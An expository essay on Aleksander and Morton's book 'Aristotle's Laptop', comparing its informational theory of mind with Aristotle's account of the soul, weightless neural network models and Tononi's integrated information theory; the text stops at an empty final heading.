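# Aristotle's Laptop: Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton on the Informational Mind

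## The book, its authors and its appeal to Aristotle

In their 2012 book *Aristotle's Laptop: The Discovery of Our Informational Mind*, Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton argue that a mind is informational, the organised set of states that a network of neurons acquires through experience. They apply this account to artificial networks as well as living brains. The title comes from a thought experiment about how the philosophy of mind would have developed if Aristotle, who shaped so much of it, had known about the science of information.

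The book runs to 232 pages and is volume 1 of the Series on Machine Consciousness. World Scientific's page for *Aristotle's Laptop* lists its intended readers as philosophers, scientists and anyone interested in consciousness, including consciousness in machines. The first of its ten chapters is an overview, and the second introduces Claude Shannon, the engineer who worked out how to measure information. Chapters 3 to 5 cover brain cells, imagination in neural networks, and the relation between neural states and the world. Chapter 6 covers information integration, an idea from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, and chapter 7 covers vision. Chapter 8 is about whether "informational mind" is an oxymoron or a new science, chapter 9 is about Freud's unconscious, and chapter 10, "Aristotle's Living Soul", returns to Aristotle. The plan seems to have changed before publication. The outline in Arrabales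 Moreno's (2012) announcement of the book, *Aristotles Laptop*, had twelve parts, including one on language and one called "Detractors and Open Minds". Neither subject appears in a chapter title of the published book.

Imperial College London lists Aleksander as Honorary Emeritus Professor in Neural Systems Engineering, a Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering and the holder of a lifetime achievement medal for informatics from 2000. Morton, also at Imperial when the book came out, had been writing with him for more than twenty years. Their textbook *An Introduction to Neural Computing* (1990) was for students with no formal mathematics. Its successor, *Neurons and Symbols: The Stuff That Mind Is Made Of* (1993), dealt with a dispute of the time over whether models built from neurons would displace models of thought built from symbols and rules. They published papers on consciousness in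 2007 and 2008.

Aleksander had written about Aristotle before. *How to Build a Mind* (2001) spends almost half its length on thinkers from Aristotle to Wittgenstein, partly in imagined conversations, which Karnow's review found too sketchy to be useful. According to Karnow, the book ends with the thesis that consciousness is a representation of the world centred on whoever is doing the representing. A version of that thesis survives in *Aristotle's Laptop* (2012), which requires a mind's states to take account of the body's own movements.

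### States and surprise

Most of the book relies on two pieces of background, the first of which is the neural network. A neuron, in the simplified form that engineers use, is a unit that receives signals from other units and produces an output that depends on them. In the simplest case, the output is either on or off. The state of the network is the pattern of on and off across all its neurons at one moment. A network of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible states, so four neurons have 16. When neurons feed back into one another, the current state helps determine the next, so the network moves through a sequence of states. Training changes which state follows which. The network's state structure is a map of every state it can enter and the transitions between them.

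The other piece is Shannon's measure of information, which he published in 1948 while working at Bell Laboratories. Aleksander and Morton, in the opening chapter of *Aristotle's Laptop*, introduce it through surprise: the more a message surprises its receiver, the more information the receiver gains. The mathematics makes this exact. If an outcome has probability p, learning that it happened gives

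I = −log₂ p bits.

Seeing a fair coin land heads, which has probability 1/2, gives 1 bit of information. Picking out one of four equally likely options gives −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The logarithm lets information add up. Two coin tosses have four equally likely results, so the probabilities multiply (1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4) while the bits add (1 + 1 = 2). An outcome that was certain beforehand has p = 1 and gives 0 bits.

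Usually an engineer cares less about one message than about a source that will go on sending them, and wants the average:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. For the fair coin H is 1 bit, and for the even four-way choice it is 2 bits. Bias lowers it. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only about 0.15 bits when it does so and about 3.3 bits on the rare tails, and the average comes to roughly 0.47 bits per toss. If the four options have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the average falls from 2 bits to 1.75.

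The same arithmetic applies to a brain or a network, which is why it interests Aleksander and Morton. Knowing which state a network of four on-off neurons is in gives 4 bits if all 16 states are equally likely, against 1 bit for a single neuron. Gamez, in *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*, uses this pair of cases to explain the book's later chapters. (David Gamez is not an outsider: he wrote a paper with both authors in 2009.)

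None of these formulas depends on what a message is about. Heads on a fair coin gives 1 bit whether the toss decides who kicks off or who goes to prison. Shannon left meaning out on purpose, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Aleksander and Morton add that he found the idea of meaning difficult, though the passage they quote gives only irrelevance as a reason. He wanted to know how much a channel could carry, and why a crackly telephone line carries less than a clear one. Leaving meaning out does no harm for that purpose, but it is the main thing a theory of mind still has to supply, since thoughts are about something. Aleksander and Morton note that some communication engineers did want the measure to include meaning, and much of their book is about how to do this.

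### The argument of the opening chapter

The chapter begins with virtual worlds. In January 2012, Aleksander and Morton estimated that more than 300 million people were using laptops or personal computers, and that about 50 million of them were visiting online worlds populated by virtual creatures. A philosopher may ask in what sense such a creature exists. Some have gone further and suggested that virtual objects exist in a computer much as a mind exists in a brain. Aleksander and Morton keep part of this idea but make the computer less central. They argue that virtual objects can also exist, just as vividly, as states of neural networks. Living brains had such objects long before there were programmers. Some of them are ordinarily called thoughts, which build up through living and are not programmed in. Aleksander and Morton acknowledge that others had already called the mind a virtual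 object that emerges from a neural network. They want to take the next step and explain that such an object consists of information.

Aleksander and Morton credit Aristotle with shaping philosophy and science up to the present with unequalled clarity, but he could not have known what "informational" means. His ideas live on in modern philosophy of mind, and Aleksander and Morton suggest this might be one reason some philosophers resist the idea that the mind is informational. If Aristotle had owned a laptop, he might have closed the gap himself. Their appeal to him reflects a complaint that scientists and philosophers have fallen out. Scientists say that philosophy adds nothing anyone can verify, and philosophers take scientific certainty for arrogance. Aleksander and Morton hope information can be common ground.

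Aleksander and Morton then need to define information. An internet search gives them four definitions, including a message received and understood, and knowledge acquired through study. Most of the four presuppose a mind, so they don't help explain minds. Aleksander and Morton therefore start from the least inviting definition, Shannon's numerical measure of the uncertainty of an outcome. They support the choice with Lord Kelvin's view that a subject becomes a science once people can measure it.

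The argument is modest, and Aleksander and Morton hedge it themselves. It offers a possible cause for philosophers' reluctance, but even if that cause is real, the reluctant philosophers could still be right, because an inherited view may be true. They also have a reason unrelated to Aristotle. Shannon set meaning aside, so a critic may accept every formula above and still doubt that bits have much to do with thinking. The thought experiment can make a reader more willing to consider the hypothesis, but it doesn't support it. The book's support for the hypothesis comes mainly from the neural models.

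### What Aristotle said about the soul

Aristotle's own theory is closer to the book's than the thought experiment's story of a missing concept suggests. He analyses things into matter and form. In a bronze statue of Hermes, the bronze is the matter and the Hermes shape is the form, and the bronze is a statue only because it has that shape. In *On the Soul* (often cited as *De Anima*), he treats living things the same way, with the body as the matter and the soul as the form. On this view, asking whether soul and body are one is as pointless as asking whether a piece of wax and the shape stamped into it are one.

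Aristotle uses "form" to mean more than outline. If an eye were an animal, he says, sight would be its soul, and an eye that cannot see is an eye in name only, like a statue's. He also distinguishes two ways a form can be actual, which he compares to having knowledge and using it. The soul is actual in the first way, because a sleeping animal still has a soul.

According to Aristotle, souls differ in what they enable a body to do. Plants feed, grow and reproduce. Animals also perceive, and touch is the only sense they all have. Human beings also think. The capacities build on one another, so whatever perceives also feeds itself. Aristotle compares the series to geometrical figures, where a square potentially contains a triangle. He concludes that a general definition of soul is possible but leaves out what is particular to each kind. The article *Body and soul in Aristotle* points out that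 he calls his definition of the soul as the form of a natural body with organs only a sketch.

Aristotle's account of perception is the part of his psychology that reads most like a theory of information. A sense, he writes, takes on the perceptible form of a thing without its matter, as wax takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking the gold. Plants get warm and cold but feel nothing, because they take in form and matter together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Psychology* (2000) gives the example of tofu stored beside garlic, which comes to smell of garlic without perceiving the smell. Scholars still dispute what "taking on the form" means. On the most literal reading, an eye looking at a speckled egg becomes speckled itself, while on looser readings the likeness between eye and egg is closer to that between a blueprint and a house.

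For Aristotle, imagination is a movement that perception leaves behind. It resembles the original sensation and can continue with the eyes shut, as in dreams. Thought depends on it, since the soul never thinks without an image. Thinking, like perceiving, means receiving forms, but the intellect can think anything, so Aristotle argues that it can have no character of its own that would get in the way. Before it thinks, it is nothing actual, like a tablet on which nobody has yet written. From this he infers that it has no bodily organ, and in one short, much-disputed chapter he calls an active kind of mind immortal and eternal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty in saying that the intellect receives forms. Dough is already dough before it takes the shape of a cookie, but if the intellect is nothing actual before it thinks, it is hard to see what there is to receive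 the form.

### Form and state structure

Gamez quotes Aleksander and Morton as identifying the mind with the state structure of specialised parts of a neural brain, living or artificial. The comparison below is between this claim and Aristotle's text, and does not draw on the book's closing chapter on the soul.

A state structure resembles an Aristotelian form in several ways. Both are ways in which material is organised, and asking whether a state structure and its neurons are one thing or two seems as idle as asking the same about wax and its shape. The signet ring is a fair comparison for the training Aleksander and Morton rely on, in which input from the world leaves its pattern in the neurons while the object itself stays outside. Gamez adds that the pattern need not look like the object, so long as the mapping is consistent, which puts the book nearer to the blueprint reading of Aristotle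 than to the speckled-eye reading. The distinction between having knowledge and using it also carries over rather well, since a network keeps its state structure whatever it is doing and exercises it by being in one particular state.

But this last parallel fits learned knowledge better than it fits the soul. Aristotle gives every living thing a soul from birth to death, even an oak, which has no neurons, whereas an informational mind has to be built up by experience. Koons (2025) explains in *Aristotle's Many Lives* that by "soul" Aristotle meant whatever makes some bodies alive, not the mind. Koons thinks he would have granted souls to bacteria without supposing that they were aware of anything. A state structure could at most stand in for the perceiving, imagining and thinking parts of the soul. It doesn't account for digestion, which Aristotle put first because every other capacity in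 a mortal creature depends on it.

Artificial networks also fit the parallel poorly. Aristotle says that an axe's form is not a soul, because an axe is not a natural body that can start and stop its own movement. He would presumably have denied that a laptop has a soul for the same reason.

A form determines what a thing is, which a number of bits cannot do. Suppose a sculptor is equally likely to cast Hermes or Athena. Learning which statue the sculptor cast gives 1 bit either way, even though the two forms are quite different. The part of the book's theory that resembles form is the state structure, with its particular states and the routes between them. Shannon's formula measures how much is learned from finding the network in one of those states, but it doesn't identify the state or what the state depicts. The publisher makes things worse in the blurb by asking what would have happened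 if Aristotle had declared information to be the "matter" of mind, because in his vocabulary the matter would be the neurons.

The two theories differ most on the intellect, the part of Aristotle's soul closest to what we call the mind. Aleksander and Morton place the mind in specific areas of a neural brain, while Aristotle denies that the intellect has an organ, because it must be able to take on any form whatever. A network of n on-off neurons has 2ⁿ states, an enormous number for any real brain but a finite one. A modern reader will probably side with Aleksander and Morton and drop the organless intellect, but the disagreement still makes the thought experiment look less promising. Aristotle already had the idea of a pattern that passes from a thing to a perceiver without the thing's material. A laptop would have given him a way to measure such patterns, but measuring them has no bearing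 on whether the intellect needs an organ, and the intellect is the part of the mind he did not tie to the body.

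## The claim that mind is informational and the neural models behind it

Aleksander and Morton state their full hypothesis on pages 152 and 153 of the book, in a passage that Gamez reproduces. They propose that a mind is the state structure of certain specialised parts of a neural brain, living or artificial, and that iconic learning creates this structure by copying input from the world into the states of the neurons. The specialised parts must compensate for the muscle movements with which the body explores the world, so that their states represent the world itself. Their neurons must also interact strongly enough to make each state unique and indivisible, two terms that Aleksander and Morton base on Tononi's work. Gamez takes the hypothesis as an account of conscious minds in particular.

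Because the mind is a state structure, it includes every state a person could reach and the routes between them, not just what the brain is doing now. A person thinking of a butterfly is in one of these states. Aleksander (2022), in *From Turing to Conscious Machines*, describes thought as a flow along the routes between states, which perception or the condition of the body may steer. Since the definition is restricted to specialised parts, some neural activity may belong to no mind. The definition as worded also requires learning, so a brain that had the right states without acquiring them from experience would not have a mind.

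In the opening chapter, Aleksander and Morton call thoughts "virtual objects". The term comes from computing, where a virtual machine is one that runs on a host machine, as a simulated games console runs on a laptop. In *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, Aleksander and Morton (2009) point out that the properties of a virtual machine can be studied without referring to its host. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already described consciousness as a virtual machine running in the brain. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley added that several must run at once, since a headache may come with thoughts of phoning a doctor, cooking a meal and paying the bills. On the general view that Ned Block set out, a mental state can have any coding, provided it leads to the right further states and behaviour, so pain is whatever disposes someone to say "ouch". But Aleksander and Morton also want the state to represent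 the world directly, in as much detail as the system is to be conscious of.

Aleksander's later article describes how one such object forms. Light from a butterfly sets off a pattern of firing, and learning adjusts the neurons until the pattern can sustain itself. The pattern persists when the person blinks and is now one of that person's states. If the person sees something else after the butterfly, its pattern is added too, along with a link from the first to the second. Over a lifetime these states and links build up into a mind, and nobody has written any of them in. This is harder to say of the simulations, where an engineer chooses the wiring, the learning rule and the pictures. For the models, "not put there by a programmer" can mean only that the engineer doesn't write the states themselves.

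### Iconic learning in four neurons

Most artificial neurons multiply their inputs by adjustable weights and add up the results. Aleksander and Morton prefer "weightless" neurons. *A brief introduction to Weightless Neural Systems*, by Aleksander, De Gregorio and colleagues, treats each one as a small piece of computer memory that holds a lookup table. The neuron's on-off inputs select a row, which stores its on-off output. A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ rows, one for each pattern it could receive.

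Before training, every row holds a u, for undecided, and the neuron's output is random. During training, an extra input called the teaching line carries the desired output, and the neuron stores that output in the row for the current input pattern. If later training contradicts the entry, the row goes back to u. When a trained neuron receives a pattern that was not in its training, it gives the output stored for the nearest training pattern, where distance is the number of places in which two patterns differ (the Hamming distance). If no single pattern is nearest, the output is again random.

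The teaching lines described so far could be used to make a single neuron switch on for Einstein and off for everybody else. In iconic learning, each neuron's teaching line instead comes from a point in the input picture, so the neuron learns to output that point's value, and together the neurons reproduce the picture or a sample of it. The neurons also receive one another's outputs, so they learn to produce the picture when the network is already in the state that pictures it.

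A network of four neurons, far smaller than any in the book, can illustrate the process. Each neuron receives the outputs of all four, including its own.

1. The trainer puts the network in state 1100 and holds 1100 on the teaching lines. In the row for 1100, neurons 1 and 2 store a 1, and neurons 3 and 4 store a 0.
2. The trainer does the same with 0011. In that row, neurons 1 and 2 store a 0, and neurons 3 and 4 store a 1.
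3. The network now starts from 1110, which was not in the training. This differs from 1100 in one place and from 0011 in three, so every neuron gives its response to 1100. The next state is 1100.
4. From 1100 the neurons produce 1100 again, and the network stays there. The state is an attractor.

The same rule fixes the rest of the state structure:

| Starting state | Places different from 1100 | Places different from 0011 | Next state |
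|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0 | 4 | 1100 |
| 1110 | 1 | 3 | 1100 |
| 0111 | 3 | 1 | 0011 |
| 1010 | 2 | 2 | random |

Of the 16 possible states, five lead to 1100 and five to 0011. The other six are equally far from both, so from these the network jumps at random until it lands on one of those ten. Before training, it jumped at random from all 16.

The only change needed to teach the network a sequence is to hold the next pattern on the teaching lines instead of the current one. Training it to produce 0011 from 1100, and 1100 from 0011, makes it alternate between the two forever without outside input. The larger models run without input on the same principle.

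### Networks that store faces

According to Gamez, the book's models typically use a layer of 9,604 neurons (98 × 98) trained on black and white images. Feedback between the neurons lets them reconstruct a pattern from a noisy or incomplete version and learn sequences of patterns. After training, a network cut off from its input can run through a series of states that resembles dreaming or imagination.

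In *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, Aleksander and Gamez (2009) give detailed results for networks of the same size. They trained a layer on pictures of Einstein, Mandela, Obama and Sarkozy. When each neuron received connections from 32 randomly chosen neurons, the network consistently settled into one of the four faces, even from a random state. With six connections per neuron, Obama and Sarkozy remained stable, but Einstein and Mandela merged into a confused face. Those two pictures share large areas of white, so a neuron with few inputs may receive the same pattern from both while having to produce opposite outputs. This contradiction erases the entry for that pattern from the neuron's table.

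The pattern of connections mattered as much as their number. Aleksander and Gamez also tested a network in which each neuron connected only to the 5 × 5 square around it. This network could still recover a face from a version with 70% noise. When it started from a fully random state, it settled into patchworks of several faces, which they call "nightmarish", and 30 tests never produced the same patchwork twice. Neighbouring squares overlap, so nearby neurons tend to settle into parts of the same face, and these regions grow until they meet. Larger squares gave less fragmented results.

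In these tests the layer had no outside input. Aleksander and Gamez then added a second layer that worked roughly like a retina. When the inner layer was in the Einstein state and Obama's face appeared at the input, the inner layer moved to the Obama state within six steps. When only part of Sarkozy's face appeared, the inner layer filled in the rest. Aleksander and Gamez had to experiment somewhat with connections and training times to get both results, because attractors strong enough to complete a damaged picture can also block a new one. A network that always settles into one of four faces tolerates noise well, but it also loses much of the information in its input.

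A model in Aleksander and Morton's 2009 paper comes closer to planning. It imitates Betty, a crow at Oxford known for making tools. It uses a layer of 144 × 144 neurons, each with 288 inputs, half from the input picture and half from the network's own state. Aleksander and Morton trained it on a sequence of pictures in which a tool is made and used to get a food canister out of a jar. After training, the first picture alone set off the rest of the sequence internally, which they interpret as imagining a future action. Once the action had changed the input, the network ran through a different sequence, one for doing nothing.

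The recall results are solid, but recall from a fragment needs only stored patterns and feedback, so calling it imagination adds an interpretation. Still, iconic learning plausibly explains why, as Gamez notes, hallucinations consist of familiar kinds of sensation such as sound and colour. The patchwork faces fit this explanation fairly well, since each was new as a whole but used parts the network had already stored.

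### One world from many maps

A single layer that stores whole pictures is a poor model of human vision. The brain has many separate visual maps in different areas, for colour, movement, objects and so on, yet a person watching a red ball roll past sees one ball in one place. Aleksander and Morton discuss this problem in chapter 7. According to Gamez, their answer is depiction, in which information about the body's movements and position ties activity in the separate maps to places in an outside world.

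In their 2009 paper, Aleksander and Morton explain the mechanism with the example of an eye looking at a face. When the eye is on the nose, its muscles are in a position labelled (0, 0), and the image of the nose goes to a neural area with the same label. When the eye moves to the ear, at (1, 0), the image of the ear goes to a different area. The eye sees sharply only in its small central region, the fovea, but the internal picture can cover the whole face, and the nose keeps its place in that picture when the eye moves. If the maps for colour and movement use the same labels, the information each holds under (1, 0) is about the same spot. Aleksander and Morton call the crow model only "quasi-phenomenal" because it lacks this step, so its pictures show the scene as an onlooker would see it and not from the crow's point of view.

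Aleksander built a model called VisAw around this idea. In his Robohub article *Machine consciousness* (2014), he explains that it combines over 20,000 simulated neurons and assembles faces from small views taken in by an artificial fovea. Its display shows the parts of a face that the fovea is looking at as bright and the parts the network is supplying as dark. Citing *Aristotle's Laptop*, he also reports a test of waking from "sleep", which the experimenters simulated by blanking the input and paralysing the eye-movement mechanism.

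Depiction has better biological support than the other models. In *Models Consciousness*, a set of tutorial slides that predates the book, Aleksander (2004) calls the process "locking" a "what" signal to a "where" signal, and lists 13 neurophysiology papers as evidence that it happens in the brain. Several of the papers report cells whose activity depends on where the eyes are pointing. Such cells could do what depiction requires, but their existence doesn't establish that they make a scene feel like one world.

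Aleksander's theory of depiction appeared in 2000. A year later he introduced five "axioms" of consciousness, the first of which is depiction, and he published them with Barry Dunmall in 2003. They are assumptions drawn from introspection, and nobody has derived them from anything more basic. As Aleksander restates them in 2022, a conscious agent can

- be in states that depict parts of its world (depiction);
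- recall past experience or make up new experience (imagination);
- select what to depict or imagine (attention);
- control what it imagines in order to plan (planning);
- have emotional states that evaluate those plans (emotion).

Aleksander starts from how being conscious seems to him, then looks for neural machinery that could produce each feature of that experience. According to the 2004 slides, the five axioms seem necessary, but a sufficient set might be very large and might vary with the investigator. By Aleksander's own standard, then, a network could satisfy all five and still lack consciousness.

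The models show that such a mechanism is possible. Neurons with no program for recognising faces can store them, complete them and run through them in order without input. Whether brains work this way is a question for biology. Gamez says that Aleksander and Morton stress that their models are not exact simulations of the brain, and he places the models halfway between theory and brain. The teaching lines are an obvious gap, because Aleksander and Morton assume that something delivers the right picture to each neuron during learning.

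The models also don't show that any of their states are felt. Aleksander makes that case with a separate argument about a pinprick. He wrote in 2022 that when a pin enters a fingertip, what we really feel is the firing of neurons at the end of a chain that runs to the brain, and he concluded that conscious feelings are patterns of firing. A sceptic can accept the chain but reject the conclusion, since the firing may cause the feeling without being the feeling. The "hard problem", as David Chalmers calls it, is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. Aleksander and Morton replied in 2009 that engineers already understand how a physical network gives rise to a state structure. This explains where the states come from, but not why any of them should feel like something. Aleksander conceded in the Robohub article that it may not be possible to verify that VisAw is conscious.

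### From bits to meaning

Even apart from the question of feeling, a mind has thoughts about things, and Shannon's measure leaves out what a message is about. If the trainer of the four-neuron network uses 1010 and 0101 instead of the original patterns, the network still has 16 states and two attractors, with five states leading to each and six undecided. Every quantity in bits stays the same, although the network now stores different pictures.

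In Aleksander and Gamez's experiments, the number of bits even rose as the content got worse. A quarter of the 2⁹⁶⁰⁴ possible starting states led to each face, so an observer who found the network in the Einstein state learned only log₂ 4 = 2 bits about where it had started. The networks with local wiring ended in many different patchworks, and fewer starting states led to each, so each patchwork gave more than 2 bits. Aleksander and Gamez describe these patchworks as largely "mixed up and meaningless", yet a theory that measured minds by the number of bits alone would rank the networks that produced them higher.

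The philosopher Luciano Floridi, as Gamez reports it, distinguishes data, which are differences such as a neuron being on or off, from information, which is data that have meaning. Gamez argues that the states in Aleksander and Morton's networks start as data, but that iconic learning relates them to each other and to the world, so they can plausibly be called information. This is the book's best answer to the problem. The state that pictures Einstein is about Einstein because his picture produced it, so we don't need to count bits to explain the connection.

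The answer has an awkward consequence, which Gamez also raises. Suppose a system learns a series of iconic states, an engineer copies it, and both systems then run without input in a completely different environment. They go through identical states, so presumably they are equally conscious, even though only one of them learned. One can reply that the copy inherits its meaning, much as a photocopy of a portrait is still a picture of the sitter. That may explain why the copy's states have meaning, but it doesn't explain why a history of learning should affect what a system experiences now. Tononi's theory doesn't require such a history. Negro (2023), in *Consciousness and Content from the Perspective of the Integrated Information Theory*, argues that on that theory consciousness explains content, whereas Aleksander and Morton begin with content that learning provides.

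Another solution is to rely on how states relate to each other instead of on their history. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether such relations can determine what a neuron represents. He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output neurons and tried to work out which neuron stood for which digit. He used only the similarities between the neurons' incoming connections, which he compared with the average pattern from five networks whose labels he knew. For networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, he matched every neuron to its digit. For networks with standard training he matched 38%, compared with 10% by chance, though both kinds recognised digits about equally well.

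When Lässig used only two output neurons, accuracy fell to chance, because the similarity between two things is the same in both directions. The four-neuron network has the same weakness, since its two attractors are mirror images and the relations between them don't indicate which is which. A brain with a vast number of states would be much less symmetrical, so Lässig's result gives Gamez's argument some support. But Lässig's networks learned from labels, not iconically, and his method still needed five already labelled networks. Relations can narrow down what a state represents when labelled networks are available for comparison, but it remains uncertain whether they could do so without them.

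### Whether information is anything physical

In *The Ontological Impossibility of Digital Consciousness*, Manzotti and Owcarz (2020) reject every informational theory of consciousness, whatever it adds about meaning. They argue that consciousness is a real physical phenomenon and that any such phenomenon needs a physical basis. Since information is not physical, they conclude that it cannot be the basis of consciousness.

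Manzotti and Owcarz mainly argue that information isn't physical. They ask the reader to imagine a long row of dominoes that spring back up after falling, so that people can signal along it. If the first tile A falls, the last tile Z almost certainly falls too, or P(Z | A) ≈ 1. Each tile knocks over the next, and nothing else travels from A to Z. Saying that the row carries a bit of information is a convenient way to summarize that probability. They compare information to a centre of mass. Physicists can treat the Earth's gravity as if it came from a single point, but every particle of the planet does some of the pulling, and a computer that adds up the pull of all the particles can calculate the gravity without using that point.

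This argument succeeds against the idea that a mind could be made of information as a table is made of wood. Aleksander and Morton invite the objection in the opening chapter of *Aristotle's Laptop*, where they ask what virtual objects are made of and answer that they are informational. The argument is less effective against the hypothesis on pages 152 and 153. A state structure is already a table of conditional probabilities. In the four-neuron network, 1110 leads to 1100 with probability 1, and 1010 leads to each of the 16 states with probability 1/16. Aleksander and Morton can agree that the neurons are the only causes and that the table describes how they are organised. The remaining question is whether a mind could be a way neurons are organised, and the domino example doesn't settle that. Tononi's theory, the main target of Manzotti and Owcarz, has a similar defence. Albantakis (2022)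 explains in *To be or to know?* that "information" in that theory means only that an experience is specific and not generic, which requires no extra substance.

Gamez has since moved towards the critics. In his 2014 review he used Floridi's distinction in the book's favour, but Gamez (2018), in *Information Theories of Consciousness*, rejects the distinction, arguing that any measurable difference means something to somebody. His example is a set of voltages from a computer's memory. If he counts those above 0.75 volts as 1 and applies the standard code for letters, they spell "red". With a threshold of 0.55 volts and a different code, the same voltages spell "blue". Neither word is the correct one, and the computer behaves the same way whichever he chooses.

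He concludes that theories linking consciousness to information should become theories about patterns in particular physical materials. Aleksander and Morton could accept this fairly easily for living brains, because their hypothesis already specifies neurons and a history that connects the neurons' states to the world. It would be harder to reconcile with the words "living or artificial", which imply that the same pattern is a mind in either material.

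## Information integration: Tononi's theory, its measures and possible tests

Aleksander and Morton require a mind's states to be unique and indivisible. They take this requirement mainly from Giulio Tononi's papers of 2004 and 2008, which they discuss in chapter 6. Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with integrated information and measures how much of it a system has with a number, Φ (phi).

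In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi begins with two devices that hardly anyone thinks are conscious, a photodiode and a camera. A photodiode that beeps when a screen lights up can distinguish light from dark, as a person can. Tononi attributes the difference between them to the number of alternatives. The photodiode has two states, so entering one gives 1 bit. A person who sees the lit screen rules out every frame of every film ever made. But a large number of states isn't enough. An idealised one-megapixel camera has a sensor made of a million photodiodes, so it has 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible states and gives 1,000,000 bits. Cutting the sensor into separate photodiodes would not change its performance, because none of them affects any other. By contrast, Tononi says that when surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of a brain, the result is two separate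 subjects of experience.

In the book's terms, the photodiode lacks uniqueness and the camera lacks indivisibility. The figures Gamez gives, 1 bit for one neuron and 4 bits for four, measure uniqueness. Indivisibility is the extent to which the elements produce a state by acting on one another.

### Calculating Φ

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, give a method for small networks that change in steps. (They write the quantity as a lower-case φ.)

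1. Treat every possible previous state of the network as equally likely.
2. Work out which of these states could have led to the present one. The resulting drop in uncertainty is the effective information.
3. Cut the network into parts, replace every signal that crosses the cut with noise, and work out how much each part still specifies about its own past.
4. Repeat this for every possible cut, and find the one where the whole adds least to its parts, after a correction for the sizes of the parts. The amount it adds there is Φ.

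A system can have effective information without integrating it. If two units each copy their own state and are now in state 10, they must have been in 10 before, which picks out one of four possibilities and so gives 2 bits of effective information. But no signal crosses a cut between them, and each unit's current state still specifies its own previous state, so the whole adds nothing and Φ is 0. If each unit instead copies the other, state 10 can only have come from 01, which is again 2 bits. The cut now replaces each unit's only input with noise, so neither unit specifies anything about its own past, and Φ is 2 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi also consider two such pairs with no links between the pairs. The four units together have 4 bits of effective information but a Φ of 0.

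### What learning does to the balance

Iconic learning reduces uniqueness but increases indivisibility, and the book requires both. Gamez points out that an untrained weightless network jumps at random between its states, so it has maximum uniqueness and no indivisibility. For the four-neuron network, maximum uniqueness is 4 bits. Once the network has learned 1100 and 0011, it ends up in each equally often, so finding out which one it is in gives only 1 bit. But the neurons now affect one another. For state 1100, Balduzzi and Tononi's method gives a Φ of about 0.3 bits, up from 0 before training, if we consider only cuts into two parts, as Balduzzi and Tononi usually do.

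Balduzzi and Tononi would give the untrained network 0 bits instead of 4. They measure effective information, which is 0 here because the network's present state provides no information about its previous one. So the book's uniqueness, at least as Gamez understands it, is not quite the quantity used to calculate Φ.

Attractors also have low Φ, which matters more for the book because its networks remember a face by settling into an attractor. Balduzzi and Tononi tested a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory, with eight elements and six attractors. Of its 256 possible states, the six attractors had the lowest Φ. In an attractor, all the elements reinforce the current state, so each part can rule out most possible previous states by itself, and the whole network rules out few more. Φ was highest in states where closely linked pairs of elements were each settled but the pairs conflicted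 with one another. Balduzzi and Tononi also optimised an eight-element network for Φ. It had no attractors, and its Φ was above 1.1 bits 70% of the time, compared with about 0.3 bits for a Hopfield network near an attractor.

An eight-element network is far smaller than a brain, and the hypothesis requires only "sufficiently high" integration, without giving a figure. But if the result holds for larger networks, Φ would be near its lowest when someone steadily recalls a face. Aleksander and Morton would then need to explain why such a vivid state has such a low Φ.

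### Approximating and revising Φ

The number of possible cuts makes Φ impractical to calculate for large systems. There are 15 ways to divide four elements into groups, 115,975 for ten elements and about 52 trillion for 20. Finding the part of a system where Φ is highest requires repeating the search for every subset of elements. Gamez puts the practical limit at about 20 elements, while the book's face networks have 9,604. Balduzzi and Tononi accept that nobody could feasibly calculate Φ for parts of the human brain, even with complete knowledge of the wiring.

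In 2011, Gamez and Aleksander proposed a faster measure, called liveliness, which uses the causal relationships between neurons to identify the most integrated areas. They compared it with Φ on a set of test networks and found that it approximated Φ reasonably well for some patterns of connection and scaled much better to larger networks. Nobody can calculate Φ for large networks, so the approximation cannot be checked where it would be most useful.

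Other substitutes give conflicting results. *Measuring integrated information* compares six candidate measures on simulated networks of eight nodes, and no two agree consistently across all the analyses. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* describes three two-unit systems that have the same integrated information but work in radically different ways, so a single measure can miss such differences.

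Tononi's definition of integrated information has changed since the book came out. According to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), there was only one kind until version 3.0 of the theory, which separated the integrated information of individual mechanisms (φ) from that of the system they form (Φ). Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version, IIT 4.0, which starts from the essential properties of experience and derives what a physical system must be like to have experience.

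A later refinement has a surprising effect on the two units that copy each other. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, explains that the system's integrated information, φₛ, now has an extra limit. It can't exceed −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the next state that the system specifies. If the two units copy each other with reliability η and both are on, then

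φₛ = min{2η² log₂(2η), −2 log₂ η}.

With 75% reliability, this is the smaller of 0.658 and 0.830, so φₛ is 0.658. Two self-copying units still score 0. But with perfect reliability, the second term is 0, so the pair that had a Φ of 2 bits in 2008 now has no integrated information. The same rule would give 0 to the trained four-neuron network in state 1100, because its next state is certain, and to any noise-free network resting in an attractor.

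The choice of version matters even more for the rings of units in Mayeux (2026), *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*. Each unit turns on if an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two neighbours. Mayeux proves that when every unit is on, Φ exceeds 2.6 × 10⁷ for a ring of 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for a ring of 40. But the units follow this rule without error, so under the refinement that Tanabe describes, φₛ would be 0 and the ring would not be conscious.

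### Stones, grids and copies

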